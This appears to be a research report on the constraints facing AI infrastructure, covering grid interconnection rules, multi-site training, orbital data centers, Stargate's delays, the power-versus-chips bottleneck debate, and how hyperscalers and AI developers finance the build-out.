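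Wood Mackenzie argues that the power industry focuses too much on flexibility, because both grid operators and data centers ultimately want firm service. In ECD Online's *Is data centre development outpacing the grid?*, Wood Mackenzie's Seiple calls flexible connections "a stopgap, not a long-term solution". A stopgap would still be valuable to an AI developer who needs power before new transmission lines are ready. Seiple's stronger point is that other customers could end up paying for much of the new transmission. Grid operators plan nearly $100 billion of it, partly to give users with flexible connections firm service later.

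### Trials and rules in 2025 and 2026

EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* reports that AI data centers adjusted their power use to the grid's needs in the program's first demonstrations. EPRI runs DCFlex with utilities and technology companies, both of which would gain from faster connections. This flexibility could also benefit other customers. Construction Dive cites a 2026 Duke study in which cutting data centers' peak demand by 1% to 2% lowered electricity rates by 0.5% to 2.8%.

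Data centers still cause problems by disconnecting from the grid without warning, as they did in Virginia in 2024. On July 22, 2026, a routine transmission line fault led data centers in PJM's region to switch nearly 3.9 GW to their own generators, the largest such event in PJM's history. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), this disturbed voltage and frequency across the shared grid of the eastern United States. PJM has since proposed rules that would require large computing sites to stay connected through such faults. A flexible data center therefore has to keep its load steady when something fails elsewhere on the grid, as well as reduce it when the operator asks.

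The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, has begun to demand rules for flexible users. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) notes that in June 2026 FERC approved a conditional service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains. That month FERC also told six grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, suggests defining a large load as a new user of at least 50 MW at one site. It calls such a user flexible if it is willing and able to limit the power it draws from the grid.

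On October 9 FERC rejected the plan PJM filed in August, under which data centers without new supply would lose power first. T&D World reports that FERC thought the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that commissioner David Rosner agrees that most data centers should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency but wants state regulators to make that rule.

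All six grid operators have filed proposals. PJM's would add an interim service and a non-firm service, which doesn't guarantee the user power at every hour. PJM asked for both to start on March 16, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). It also wants to study new loads and new power plants in a single 12-month process, but the first application window wouldn't open until late November 2027. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the proposals differ by region on how users' power would be curtailed and whether users must bring their own supply. A developer with sites in several regions will therefore have to plan for several sets of rules.

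These orders don't cover Texas, which started earlier. Since 2022 ERCOT has had an interim process for large users that want to connect within two years, and it proposed that its studies treat users that accept its control as flexible. By 2023 more than 750 MW of such computing load had registered, and one cryptocurrency miner earned more in a month from cutting its power use than from mining. An AI developer would need much higher payments, or a much faster connection, to make the same choice.

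### Training one model at many sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW in one place might still get a few hundred megawatts in each of many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes how to train a single model that way. Its detailed design has 23 sites from Illinois to Georgia, each near a gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of capacity that usually goes unused.

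In data parallelism, every site keeps a full copy of the model's weights and processes its own share of each batch of text. It uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list with one suggested adjustment for each weight. The sites pass their gradients around a ring of fiber-optic cable, combine them and apply the same adjustments to every copy before starting the next batch.

Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion weights, trained for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns. Epoch AI puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which gives 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds.

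Each update involves 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). Sending them over a link that carries 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of glass fiber, so the 4,800-kilometer ring adds 24 milliseconds. Together, these delays equal about 4.5% of the time spent on each batch. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days.

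The link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers. Developers can't use the internet instead, because a single update would take 32 hours over an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second. Some groups train smaller models over the internet with methods that exchange less data, but according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, they are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the frontier developers this decade.

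Developers have already tried smaller versions. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained at several sites. These cases show that the basic method works, but a project with 23 sites and 10 GW would be far larger. In much of today's training, models attempt tasks and learn from the results, which is easier to split among sites than the example in Epoch AI's design.

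The gas plants are the weakest part of the plan. The largest one in the design, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs mainly when demand peaks. The grid needs its power back at those times, and one heat wave could affect many sites at once. Epoch AI says a cluster can shift work between sites, but that helps less when most of them have to cut back. Epoch AI also doubts that these particular plants would provide so much capacity and uses them only to show that the power exists. Every site would still need its own transformers, permits and grid connection.

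Epoch AI concludes that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first and link distant ones when they can't get enough power in one place. A single site has fewer connections that can fail, and it can handle future training methods that need more communication. Construction so far fits this forecast. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, for example, should pass 2 GW in 2028, and Microsoft also plans to connect its sites for training. On-site power has since made large campuses easier to supply. Epoch AI knew of no AI data center at the time that planned more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, but OpenAI's Shackelford campus will have 2.3 GW of gas engines.

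### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, and it needs no grid connection or local building permit. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-center satellites, called Starmind. So far companies have flown only experiments. The startup Starcloud ran a GPU on a satellite in late 2025 and Google did the same in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Blue Origin has applied for FCC authorization for its own network.

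The power and radiator figures in the next table come from New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The other figures are estimates that assume 25% efficient solar panels, satellites of 5 metric tons and rockets that carry 100 tons.

| | One satellite | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, at peak power | 250 kW | 4,000 |
| Solar panels | 735 m² | 2.9 km² |
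| Radiators | 110 m² | 0.44 km² |
| Weight | 5 tons | 20,000 tons |
| Rocket flights | 20 satellites per flight | 200 |

The Straits Times reports that solar power in orbit is eight times as effective as on the ground, but the advantage over a sunny site is smaller. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, between five and six times the yearly average of about 250 watts that panels in West Texas receive. Some Starmind satellites will also spend about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow.

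Heat is harder to deal with than power. A satellite can only radiate its heat, because space has no air or water to carry it away. A good radiator at 60°C gives off about 630 watts per square meter from each side, so 110 square meters with both sides exposed would shed about 140 kW. To shed 250 kW, the radiator would have to reach about 113°C, much hotter than the liquid that normally cools AI chips. Unless the radiators are larger than reported, the computers will probably average well under 250 kW. At 140 kW each, a gigawatt would take about 7,100 satellites and 360 flights.

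Launch costs depend on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, which is still making test flights. On the ground, the buildings, cooling and gas power for 1 GW of computers cost about $2.5 billion a year by the earlier estimates. If satellites last five years, the same annual spending would repay about $10 billion of launch costs at 8% interest. For 20,000 tons, that allows $500 per kilogram, with nothing left for the panels, radiators and other satellite parts. If each satellite can run only 140 kW, the figure falls to about $280 per kilogram. The short lifetime matters less for the chips, which lose most of their value in about six years anyway.

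Orbit would also suit answering users' questions better than training frontier models. A satellite with the power of one or two cabinets of chips could answer questions on its own, but training would require very fast links among thousands of moving satellites. Engineers also have to protect the chips from radiation and debris, and nobody can drive out to replace a broken part.

Starship's two most recent flights were 46 days apart, and each carried 26 Starlink internet satellites, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). At that pace, 200 flights would take 25 years. SpaceX intends to fly far more often, but it also needs about 1,700 flights for its planned Starlink network, whose satellites last about five years. Mediasat expects the first Starmind launch in the third quarter of 2027, while SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said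 in August that it would come in the fourth.

The license sets a slower schedule. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that SpaceX has until November 2033 to start and until November 2035 to launch 100,000 satellites, which would provide 25 GW at peak power. Amazon, which competes with SpaceX in satellite internet, has suggested that launching the full million could take centuries. SpaceX may not intend to launch that many. HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) notes that operators sometimes request more satellites than they plan to use. SpaceX once sought permission for 42,000 Starlink satellites and now has just over 11,000 in orbit.

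## Is electricity the first limit, and how much would it slow AI?

Electricity has delayed some of the largest American AI sites, but AI capacity has kept growing. Chips or memory may be the tighter limit over the next few years. If the power of the largest site doubled every 20 months instead of every 10, developers would reach the computing expected for January 2030 about 22 months late. AI progress might be delayed by less, perhaps nine months, if algorithms kept improving at their usual pace.

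### Three views of the bottleneck

In 2025 CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites for speed-to-power, the time until a site can draw electricity, and care much less about land or the price of power. In Memphis, for example, xAI rented generators that cost far more to run than a large plant on the grid. CSIS also wrote that hyperscalers couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had, which would make power the binding constraint.

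In December 2025, however, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, where authors give their own views, not the organization's. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that power would probably limit scaling first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

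Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects chips and memory to run short before power does. CSIS disagrees. It used SemiAnalysis's count of projects that could bring more than 80 GW of American data centers online by 2030, but judged that the biggest risk to that forecast was whether the power industry could supply them.

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. CSIS described 2025, when most developers still expected to connect to the grid. Developers have since ordered tens of gigawatts of their own generators, so power could have been the main obstacle in 2025 and no longer be in 2028.

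### How much more operators could pay

The main argument against a power bottleneck is that electricity costs very little compared with the revenue from AI chips. An Nvidia H100 and its share of the site, running nonstop at 1,700 watts, would use about 14,900 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $1,240 at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The bill falls to $880 at 71% average use, so $1,000 a year is a reasonable estimate. If the chip rents for $1.75 an hour, it brings in about $15,300 a year. Electricity would take only a third of that revenue even at five times the usual price.

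The owner also has to pay for the chips and the building, which leaves less money for electricity. By the estimates given earlier, a site with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, including $590 million for electricity, and an AI cloud company earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt in rent. If the rent figure is also per gigawatt of IT power, the owner would break even with electricity at 3.5 to 7 times the usual price, or about 29 to 58 cents per kilowatt-hour. Solar with batteries and gas backup costs less than that, at about 12.5 cents.

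Developers pay a lot extra for speed. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that an empty data center with a power supply typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Chase Lochmiller, who runs the developer Crusoe, put his company's cost at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. At the yearly charge that Epoch AI uses for buildings, the difference is $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the rent. Some of that extra cost replaces payments that would otherwise go to a utility.

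Defenders of CSIS's view can reply that a high price doesn't make electricity arrive sooner. Builders can finish a gas plant in as little as a year, but CSIS wrote in 2025 that a project that ordered turbines then probably wouldn't run before 2030. A rich company can buy another buyer's place in line, as Anthropic reportedly did with its generators, but that buyer then waits longer.

High prices eventually increase the total supply. Engine makers are expanding their factories, and Bloom Energy has gone from powering office parks to planning plants of more than two gigawatts. The price argument is therefore much stronger over three or four years than over one. It is weakest where a project needs official approval, because a developer can't get an air permit or a pipeline route by outbidding others.

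### What Stargate has delivered

Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is a test of these arguments. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April, with more than 9 GW of facility power planned by 2029. Only 0.3 GW was running, all of it in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that the first estimate, 0.6 GW, was lowered because a post by Oracle implied that only 0.2 GW of IT power was in use.

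Abilene has grown quickly since then. On September 10, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started running around November 1, which would bring the site to its full 824 MW. Oracle gave no date for them, so Epoch AI extrapolated from the time an earlier building took. If the estimate is right, Stargate's running capacity quadrupled in about six months, to roughly an eighth of the plan.

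The next table combines Epoch AI's reports with later news. The planned figures count facility power.

| Site | Planned | Power source | Latest known state | Delay and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | on-site gas and grid | probably complete in November 2026 | some buildings late, cause unclear |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | on-site gas | first building expected to run in August 2027 | first building late, cause unknown |
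| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | on-site fuel cells | buildings without power in November 2026 | air permit and gas pipeline |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | mostly on-site | first building due in October 2026 | none reported in April |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | grid | under construction | approval of the grid connection |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | grid | foundations under way in April 2026 | none reported in April |
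| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | grid | some land cleared in April 2026 | no completion date |

Crusoe opened Abilene's first two buildings about a year after construction began, but the next two, due in March 2026, fell behind. Satellite images that month showed the buildings and the on-site power plant apparently complete, but Epoch AI doesn't think the buildings were running until late May, and Cleanview wrote in June that they still weren't online. The finished power plant suggests Crusoe had enough generators. The site's larger substation may have been late, or the delay may have come from cooling or installation.

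On-site power can also fail after it is installed. Cleanview cites The Information's report that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. OpenAI later dropped a planned expansion there, but Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so the industry didn't lose that capacity.

The second Texas site is also behind schedule, but only slightly. The developer, Vantage, had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, a state filing now gives February 2027, and installing and testing the equipment should take another six months. Neither date shows whether the site's gas engines will be ready.

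Power is the obstacle for Project Jupiter in New Mexico. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that buildings are standing at the site without electricity. In October Oracle changed the design of the fuel-cell plant, a change it said would cut emissions by about 35%, and the state's environment department needed more time to study the new version. In November the department and the developers asked to cancel a permit hearing planned for December 7. The permit decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Deb Haaland's administration. Haaland has said she will pause large data-center projects on her first day in office.

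Opponents also doubt the emissions estimates. Bloom Energy tested one 65-kilowatt fuel cell and multiplied the results by 37,800, so any error in the test would grow by the same factor. The estimate could still be right, because the plant would consist of thousands of similar units, but a test of one unit can't show how much they vary.

The fuel cells need gas as well as a permit. Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD* gives February 1, 2027, as the new date for the pipeline. In July, SemiAnalysis thought gas supply problems could delay the project by a year or two, according to *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews.

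In September Oracle sent the site's developer a force majeure notice, which companies use when events beyond their control may keep them from meeting a contract. Oracle is responsible for securing the power, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*. The notice lets Oracle put off the higher rent that begins when the site is finished. Oracle says the project is on schedule and that the notice doesn't by itself mean there is a delay. The site isn't due until 2028, so it could still open on time.

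The Wisconsin site's problem is its connection to the public grid, which the transmission company can't start building until the state's utility commission approves it. ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* reports that the commission accepted the application as complete and then changed its mind, so the company had to file again in September. Oracle planned to open the site in the second half of 2027, but the research firm Aterio considers December 2027 realistic for first power and October 2028 for full power.

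Together, the New Mexico and Wisconsin sites account for 3.5 GW, more than a third of Stargate's planned capacity. Both are waiting mainly for approvals. The investment research firm IO Fund, quoted by Asianet Newsable, calls permission "the new bottleneck". These waits support CSIS's point that developers can't solve a power shortage just by spending more, but they don't show that the country lacks generators.

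Stargate also isn't typical of the industry, because OpenAI and its partners rely unusually heavily on their own power plants. Amazon used grid power for New Carlisle, a site it began for Anthropic at about the same time as Abilene. Cleanview found that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Stargate had about a fifth as much. Cleanview's count probably measures facility power, since Epoch AI's figure for IT power didn't pass 1 GW until the autumn. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that Amazon's cloud business added 3.8 GW of data centers of all kinds in 12 months, Microsoft 2 GW and xAI about 1 GW.

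### Chips and memory

A delay in powering a site reduces total AI computing only if the site's chips can't be used elsewhere. Suppose the New Mexico site gets its power a year late and Oracle installs the chips at another site in the meantime. OpenAI may lose a large campus, but the industry loses little computing. If chips are scarce, companies with powered buildings will be eager to take them.

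AI sites need enormous numbers of chips. Crusoe said that each building in Abilene would hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, so the whole campus has room for about 400,000, or nearly half a million per gigawatt of IT power. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of these chips. Each chip also needs stacks of fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large amounts.

This is probably the best reason to agree with Patel. A developer that can't get a large turbine can use engines, fuel cells, batteries or the grid, and can combine them at one site. Advanced memory has no comparable substitute, and a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. The IEA's forecast of a memory shortage through at least the end of 2027 also supports him. But power can still be the limit for a particular developer, because chip factories keep shipping every quarter while a site without a permit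 can't run at all.

Idle equipment would be the clearest evidence of what limits AI development. Chips sitting in warehouses for lack of power would show that electricity is the limit, while empty racks in powered buildings would show that chips are. CSIS reported chips without power in 2025, but companies rarely publish how many chips are waiting or how much powered space is empty. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully running by late September. Installing and testing that much equipment could account for those three months, so the chips probably didn't wait long for power.

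A shortage of power also makes better chips more valuable. The Shackelford site should provide as much computing as 3.6 million H100s with 1,400 MW of IT power, while Abilene provides as much as 1.0 million with 824 MW. Shackelford would therefore get about twice as much computing from each megawatt. A developer limited to one gigawatt could roughly double its computing by replacing Blackwell chips with the Rubin chips planned for Shackelford, if it could get enough of them.

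Public evidence suggests that the availability of power determines where many data centers are built and when they open, and will probably continue to do so through 2028. From 2027 on, however, chips and memory look at least as likely as power to limit the industry's total computing capacity, provided that developers receive most of the generators they have ordered.

### What slower growth would mean

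Suppose the largest AI site had about 1 GW of IT power in September 2026, slightly more than the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated. If power at the largest site keeps doubling every 10 months, it will reach 16 GW 40 months later, in January 2030, but only 4 GW if doubling takes 20 months.

If chips become 40% more efficient each year, the computing from each watt would multiply by 1.4^(40/12), or about 3.1, over the 40 months. Computing at the largest site would therefore grow about 49-fold if power grows fast and 12-fold if it grows slowly. The table adds a middle case and one in which power stops growing.

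| Power doubles every | Largest site, January 2030 | Growth in computing since September 2026 | When computing reaches 49 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 16 GW | 49-fold | January 2030 |
| 15 months | 6 GW | 19-fold | January 2031 |
| 20 months | 4 GW | 12-fold | November 2031 |
| never | 1 GW | 3-fold | spring 2038 |

Halving the growth rate of power slows the growth of computing by less than half, because chips keep improving. If power doubles every 10 months, computing keeps its recent pace of doubling every seven. If power took 20 months to double, computing would double every 11. A developer on this slower path would have as much computing in January 2030 as one on the faster path had in about November 2028.

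The results depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI found that efficiency improved by only 26% a year across a broader set than the leading chips. At that rate, computing would grow about 35-fold if power grows fast and 9-fold if it grows slowly. An error in the starting power figure matters less, because it would change the gigawatts in 2030 but not the growth.

Current construction is closest to the middle case. If Microsoft's Wisconsin campus follows Epoch AI's schedule and sets the record in the second quarter of 2028, the record will have doubled about every 16 months since September 2026.

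Chip supply could stop the fast case even if a developer found 16 GW. At Abilene's ratio, a 1 GW site has the computing of about 1.2 million H100s. The fast case needs 49 times that at one site, or about 60 million H100s. That is three times the computing of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, which by Epoch AI's count was equal to about 20 million H100s.

AI computing as a whole could slow less than growth at the largest site, because developers could train one model across several sites or add capacity for users at smaller ones. The calculation is most useful for showing how much delay a given change in power growth would cause.

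### How forecasters use computing

Many AI forecasts start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers use more computation. A 2020 OpenAI paper that popularized these laws found that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.05. In the example above, the fast developer has four times as much computing as the slow one in January 2030. Four to the power of 0.05 is 1.07, so the slower developer's error would be about 7% higher if both used the same methods. Forecasters then have to judge how much that gap would affect useful work, which is much less certain.

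Other forecasters extend a trend in test scores or in the length of tasks that AI systems can finish. They may not mention electricity, but the trend comes from years when computing power grew very fast. If progress depended only on computing power, a result expected after 40 months on the fast path would take 62 months on the slow one.

Better algorithms could make up part of the difference by letting developers reach the same performance with less computation, as DeepSeek did in early 2025. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. If that continued regardless of the power supply, the slow developer would reach the fast one's January 2030 level about nine months late, instead of 22 months late with growth in computing alone.

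The nine-month estimate assumes researchers can keep finding better methods with fewer chips. But they need computing to test new ideas, and some methods only show their value in large experiments. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as computing, the delay would return to 22 months. A reasonable range is therefore nine to 22 months, though a shortage could also push researchers to work harder on efficiency.

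Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow as developers find it harder to keep increasing their computing. He has stressed that more computing brings poor returns. If a model's error scales with computation to the power of −0.05, halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. Ord has also argued that many recent gains came from letting models compute for longer on each question. Those gains require extra computation every time someone uses the model, so a power shortage would limit how many people could benefit from them, even after training was finished.

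The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts more weight on AI systems that help with AI research. In its scenario, these systems speed up the search for better algorithms, which leads to more capable systems and still faster research. Slower growth in computing would push the group's dates back, because automated researchers need chips to run on and to do experiments. But they could make up for some of the lost computing by using what is available more efficiently.

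The world's AI computing has so far grown roughly as fast as the group forecast in 2025, which was 2.25-fold a year through 2027. The rough estimates given earlier imply that AI power capacity grew by half in the year to late 2026. With chips 40% more efficient, computing would have grown 2.1-fold. If power growth later fell by half, as in the example, AI systems would have to speed up algorithmic progress by about 40% to cancel the delay. The computation needed for a given result would then halve every 5.7 months instead of every eight.

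## Who is paying for the build-out, and could the money run short?

The largest technology companies pay for most AI data centers, but three of the four biggest now spend more than their businesses bring in. They and the AI developers are raising the rest from bond investors, private lenders, suppliers and the stock market. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta can probably keep borrowing through 2027. Smaller cloud companies already have trouble borrowing, and OpenAI cut its fundraising target in the autumn of 2026. The Gulf states provide perhaps a few percent of the total, though their money matters more to developers without a cloud business.

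### Spending in 2026 and 2027

The four biggest hyperscalers spent $207 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. They expect to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted $515 billion for the first nine months, so the year's total should be close to $750 billion. In January the companies had planned at least $640 billion. Fitzgerald's total for their current guidance is slightly lower, at $720 billion to $740 billion, but it includes $170 billion for Microsoft. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* describes that figure as a forecast for the year to June 2027.

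Some of this money is not being spent on AI. In the third quarter, about $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to projects outside its cloud business.

Spending will rise again in 2027, though the companies have given few figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will likely reach a trillion dollars. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* summarizes a Financial Times report that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026. At $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars would pay for 17 to 33 GW. The world added about 15 GW of AI capacity in the past year, by the rough estimate given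 earlier.

Some longer forecasts already look out of date. Arshad cites a Citigroup projection that big technology companies will spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029. If they spend about $1.75 trillion in 2026 and 2027, only about a trillion would remain for 2028 and 2029, so spending would have to fall by almost half. Citigroup may be counting a narrower kind of spending. A Brookings study, also cited by Arshad, puts American investment at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year on average.

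The developers have also made large spending promises. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, though that figure may have changed since. Anthropic had about $895 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure when it listed its shares in November, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Adding these sums to the hyperscalers' spending would count much of the money twice, because Anthropic's payments to Amazon and Google help those companies recover their construction costs.

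### What each investor gets

| Source of money | Example from 2025–2026 | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | much of the nearly $750 billion of capital spending | all of the profit and all of the risk |
| Corporate bonds | $279 billion from hyperscalers | interest, paid from the whole company's income |
| Project debt and private credit | $15.2 billion for Anthropic's data centers | higher interest, paid from one project's rent |
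| Supplier support | Broadcom's backstop for $30 billion of debt | more sales, sometimes shares |
| Private share sales | OpenAI's $122 billion round | shares, sometimes influence |
| Stock-market listings | Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering | shares that are easy to resell |
| Allied governments | Japan's $550 billion pledge | lower tariffs and part of the projects' income |
| The US government | OpenAI's proposal of a 5% public stake | a share of future profits |

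The hyperscalers' own cash, the cheapest source of funding, is running down. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion in free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending. A year later their combined free cash flow was about negative $45 billion, with Amazon accounting for $33.5 billion of the shortfall. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to be negative $163 billion in 2027.

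Bonds cover part of the gap. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that hyperscalers had issued $279 billion of bonds in 2026 by early December, more than 2.5 times the total for all of 2025. AI-related borrowers of all kinds issued more than $500 billion. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Meta wants to raise $95 billion. Business Standard calls this equity, but Finance.ua says only that Meta will issue securities with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

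A company can also let someone else own the data center. Meta has agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Others must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Private credit funds often lend to such projects directly instead of buying bonds on the market. They want higher interest because repayment depends on one site opening on time and one tenant paying.

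### Anthropic's $50 billion of debt

Anthropic's 2026 financing, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), shows how a young company can get expensive computers without buying them. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion American build-out. Other companies have since borrowed nearly that much, backed by Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

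The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. The borrower, AI XPV Platform, is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for this one transaction. It buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans. Funds managed by Apollo lead the lenders, who also include Blackstone and several global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much more than the delivered equipment could secure.

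The lenders divided the debt into three tranches, which are groups of loans with different rights to the SPV's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on what they are owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for half that, about $17 billion. Broadcom would owe $13 billion, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

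The B tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, a difference of $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on what Broadcom's backstop saves Anthropic, because the A2 lenders are repaid first and would accept a lower rate than the B lenders even without the backstop. The B tranche also shows that some lenders were willing to risk $4.5 billion with only Anthropic's rent and the resale value of used chips to repay them.

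The other $15.2 billion pays for buildings. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build the data center and then leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which leases it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the lenders' losses.

| Site | Project sponsor | IT power | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
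| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 billion |

River Bend and Meridian Arc each carry more than $12 billion of debt per gigawatt, which is Epoch AI's estimate of what a site costs excluding computing hardware. Either these sites cost more than usual, or their owners put in little of their own money.

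Lake Mariner's debt carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support. That support takes effect only when each lease begins, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years, twice as long as the chip lease.

### Where the stock listings stand

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $86.2 billion, including proceeds from extra shares sold to meet demand. The amount raised is about what it plans to invest this year and less than a third of its planned spending for 2027, so it will probably need much more outside money.

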